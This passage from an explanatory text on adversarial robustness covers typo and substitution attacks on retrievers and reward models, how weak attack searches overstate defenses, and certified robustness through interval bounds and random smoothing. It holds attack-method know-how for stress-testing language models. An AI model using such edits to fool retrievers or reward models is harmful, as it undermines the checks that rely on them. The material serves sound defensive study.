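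This measure is looser than a flip rate because it doesn't require the ranking to change. It still helps explain attacks, since a long search works mostly by accumulating small gains. If the first edit often raises the score, the search can make early progress easily. But a low failure rate for random single edits doesn't show how much a search could achieve by choosing the best edit at each step.

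A weak search can make training against attacks look far more effective than it is. Tamber and colleagues attacked a retriever with typos, before and after strong training against them. When the search used up to 128 steps and 64 candidates per step, training cut the attack success rate from 72.2% to 9.3%, apparently blocking 87% of successful attacks. When the search was 16 times as large, with up to 512 steps and 256 candidates per step, training cut the rate only from 99.7% to 78.0%, a reduction of 22%.

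They also found that larger models were not consistently more resistant to attack. Against three versions of a reward model from the Skywork series, the typo attack succeeded 86.0% of the time with 1 billion parameters, 57.3% with 3 billion and 84.0% with 8 billion.

### Proving that no substitution works

If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Certified robustness rules this out with a proof that no allowed edit can flip the classifier's label for a given text. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof. Accuracy against the strongest possible attacker lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack.

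Checking every candidate for a single substitution, as in the exhaustive test of BERT, is enough to prove whether any of them changes the prediction. Few of the news articles could have been certified as robust, though, because the single-word attack succeeded on most of them.

Brute force becomes impractical when an attacker can change more than one token. A text of 30 tokens has 435 pairs of positions, and with 30,000 candidates for each position there are about 390 billion ways to change two tokens. At the speed of the BERT test, checking them all would take about ten years.

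#### Interval bounds

Interval bounds avoid checking every combination by calculating the lowest and highest values each number in the network could take. Consider a classifier that gives each word a score and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. Suppose the allowed synonyms for three words have the following scores.

| Word | Score | Range with synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 2.0 | 1.2 to 2.0 |
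| plot | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| slow | −0.6 | −0.9 to −0.4 |

The lowest possible total is 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. This is above zero, so no combination of these synonyms can make the label negative. A text of 30 words with ten synonyms each has about 10³¹ combinations, but the same calculation needs only 30 minimum scores and their sum.

A neural network repeats this calculation layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds $b$, and the inputs lie within a distance $r$ of a central value $c$, then

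$$\text{new centre} = Wc + b, \qquad \text{new radius} = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix with every entry made positive. The text earns a certificate if, at the end, the lowest possible score for its label is higher than the highest possible score for any other.

The proof is valid, but its bounds are often too wide because it treats numbers that depend on the same word as if they could vary independently. Suppose two numbers in a network both equal $x$, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the interval method gives a range of −2 to 2. This overestimate can grow from layer to layer. Attention makes the problem worse, since changing one word can affect the weights of all the others. The method may therefore fail to certify a transformer that is completely stable on a text, unless training also kept the intervals narrow.

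#### Random smoothing

Random smoothing works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs. One version makes many copies of a text, keeps a few random words in each and masks the rest. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

Suppose each copy of a 30-word text keeps three words. If an attacker changes one word, only 10% of the copies contain it, so the vote can change by at most 10 percentage points. With two possible labels, any label with more than 60% of the vote is therefore safe against all 900,000 single substitutions. More generally, if the text has $n$ words, each copy keeps $k$ and the attacker changes $d$, the share of copies affected is

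$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and the label is safe if its share of the vote exceeds $\tfrac12 + \Delta$. With 30 words and three kept, that means about 69% for two changes and 93% for five. Six changes affect just over half the copies, so no vote, however lopsided, can guarantee the label.

In this case, an average over random alterations does limit the effect of the worst one, because the attacker can choose which word to change but not which words the classifier sees in each copy.

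A 30-word text has 4,060 possible copies that keep three words, few enough to classify them all and get an exact vote. Longer texts require sampling. If 70% of 1,000 random copies of a 30-word text get the same label, the true share is above 67% with about 95% confidence, which exceeds the 60% needed to certify the label against one changed word. A certificate based on sampling has a small chance of being wrong, which more copies can reduce.

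The main drawback is lower accuracy. A classifier given only three of a review's 30 words will often misclassify it. If it is given 15, one altered word appears in half of the copies and no certificate is possible. The certificate applies only to the whole voting system, so the original classifier, which reads the full text once, is no more robust than before.

#### Choosing the allowed edits

Both methods protect only against the edits their proofs cover. A certificate for synonym substitutions does not apply to typos or added sentences. Extending the proof to every possible word would not fix this, because some substitutions should change the label.

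Someone therefore has to specify in advance which edits preserve the correct label. This is feasible for a list of synonyms but not for every way of describing an injury in a story, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on human attackers instead of certificates.
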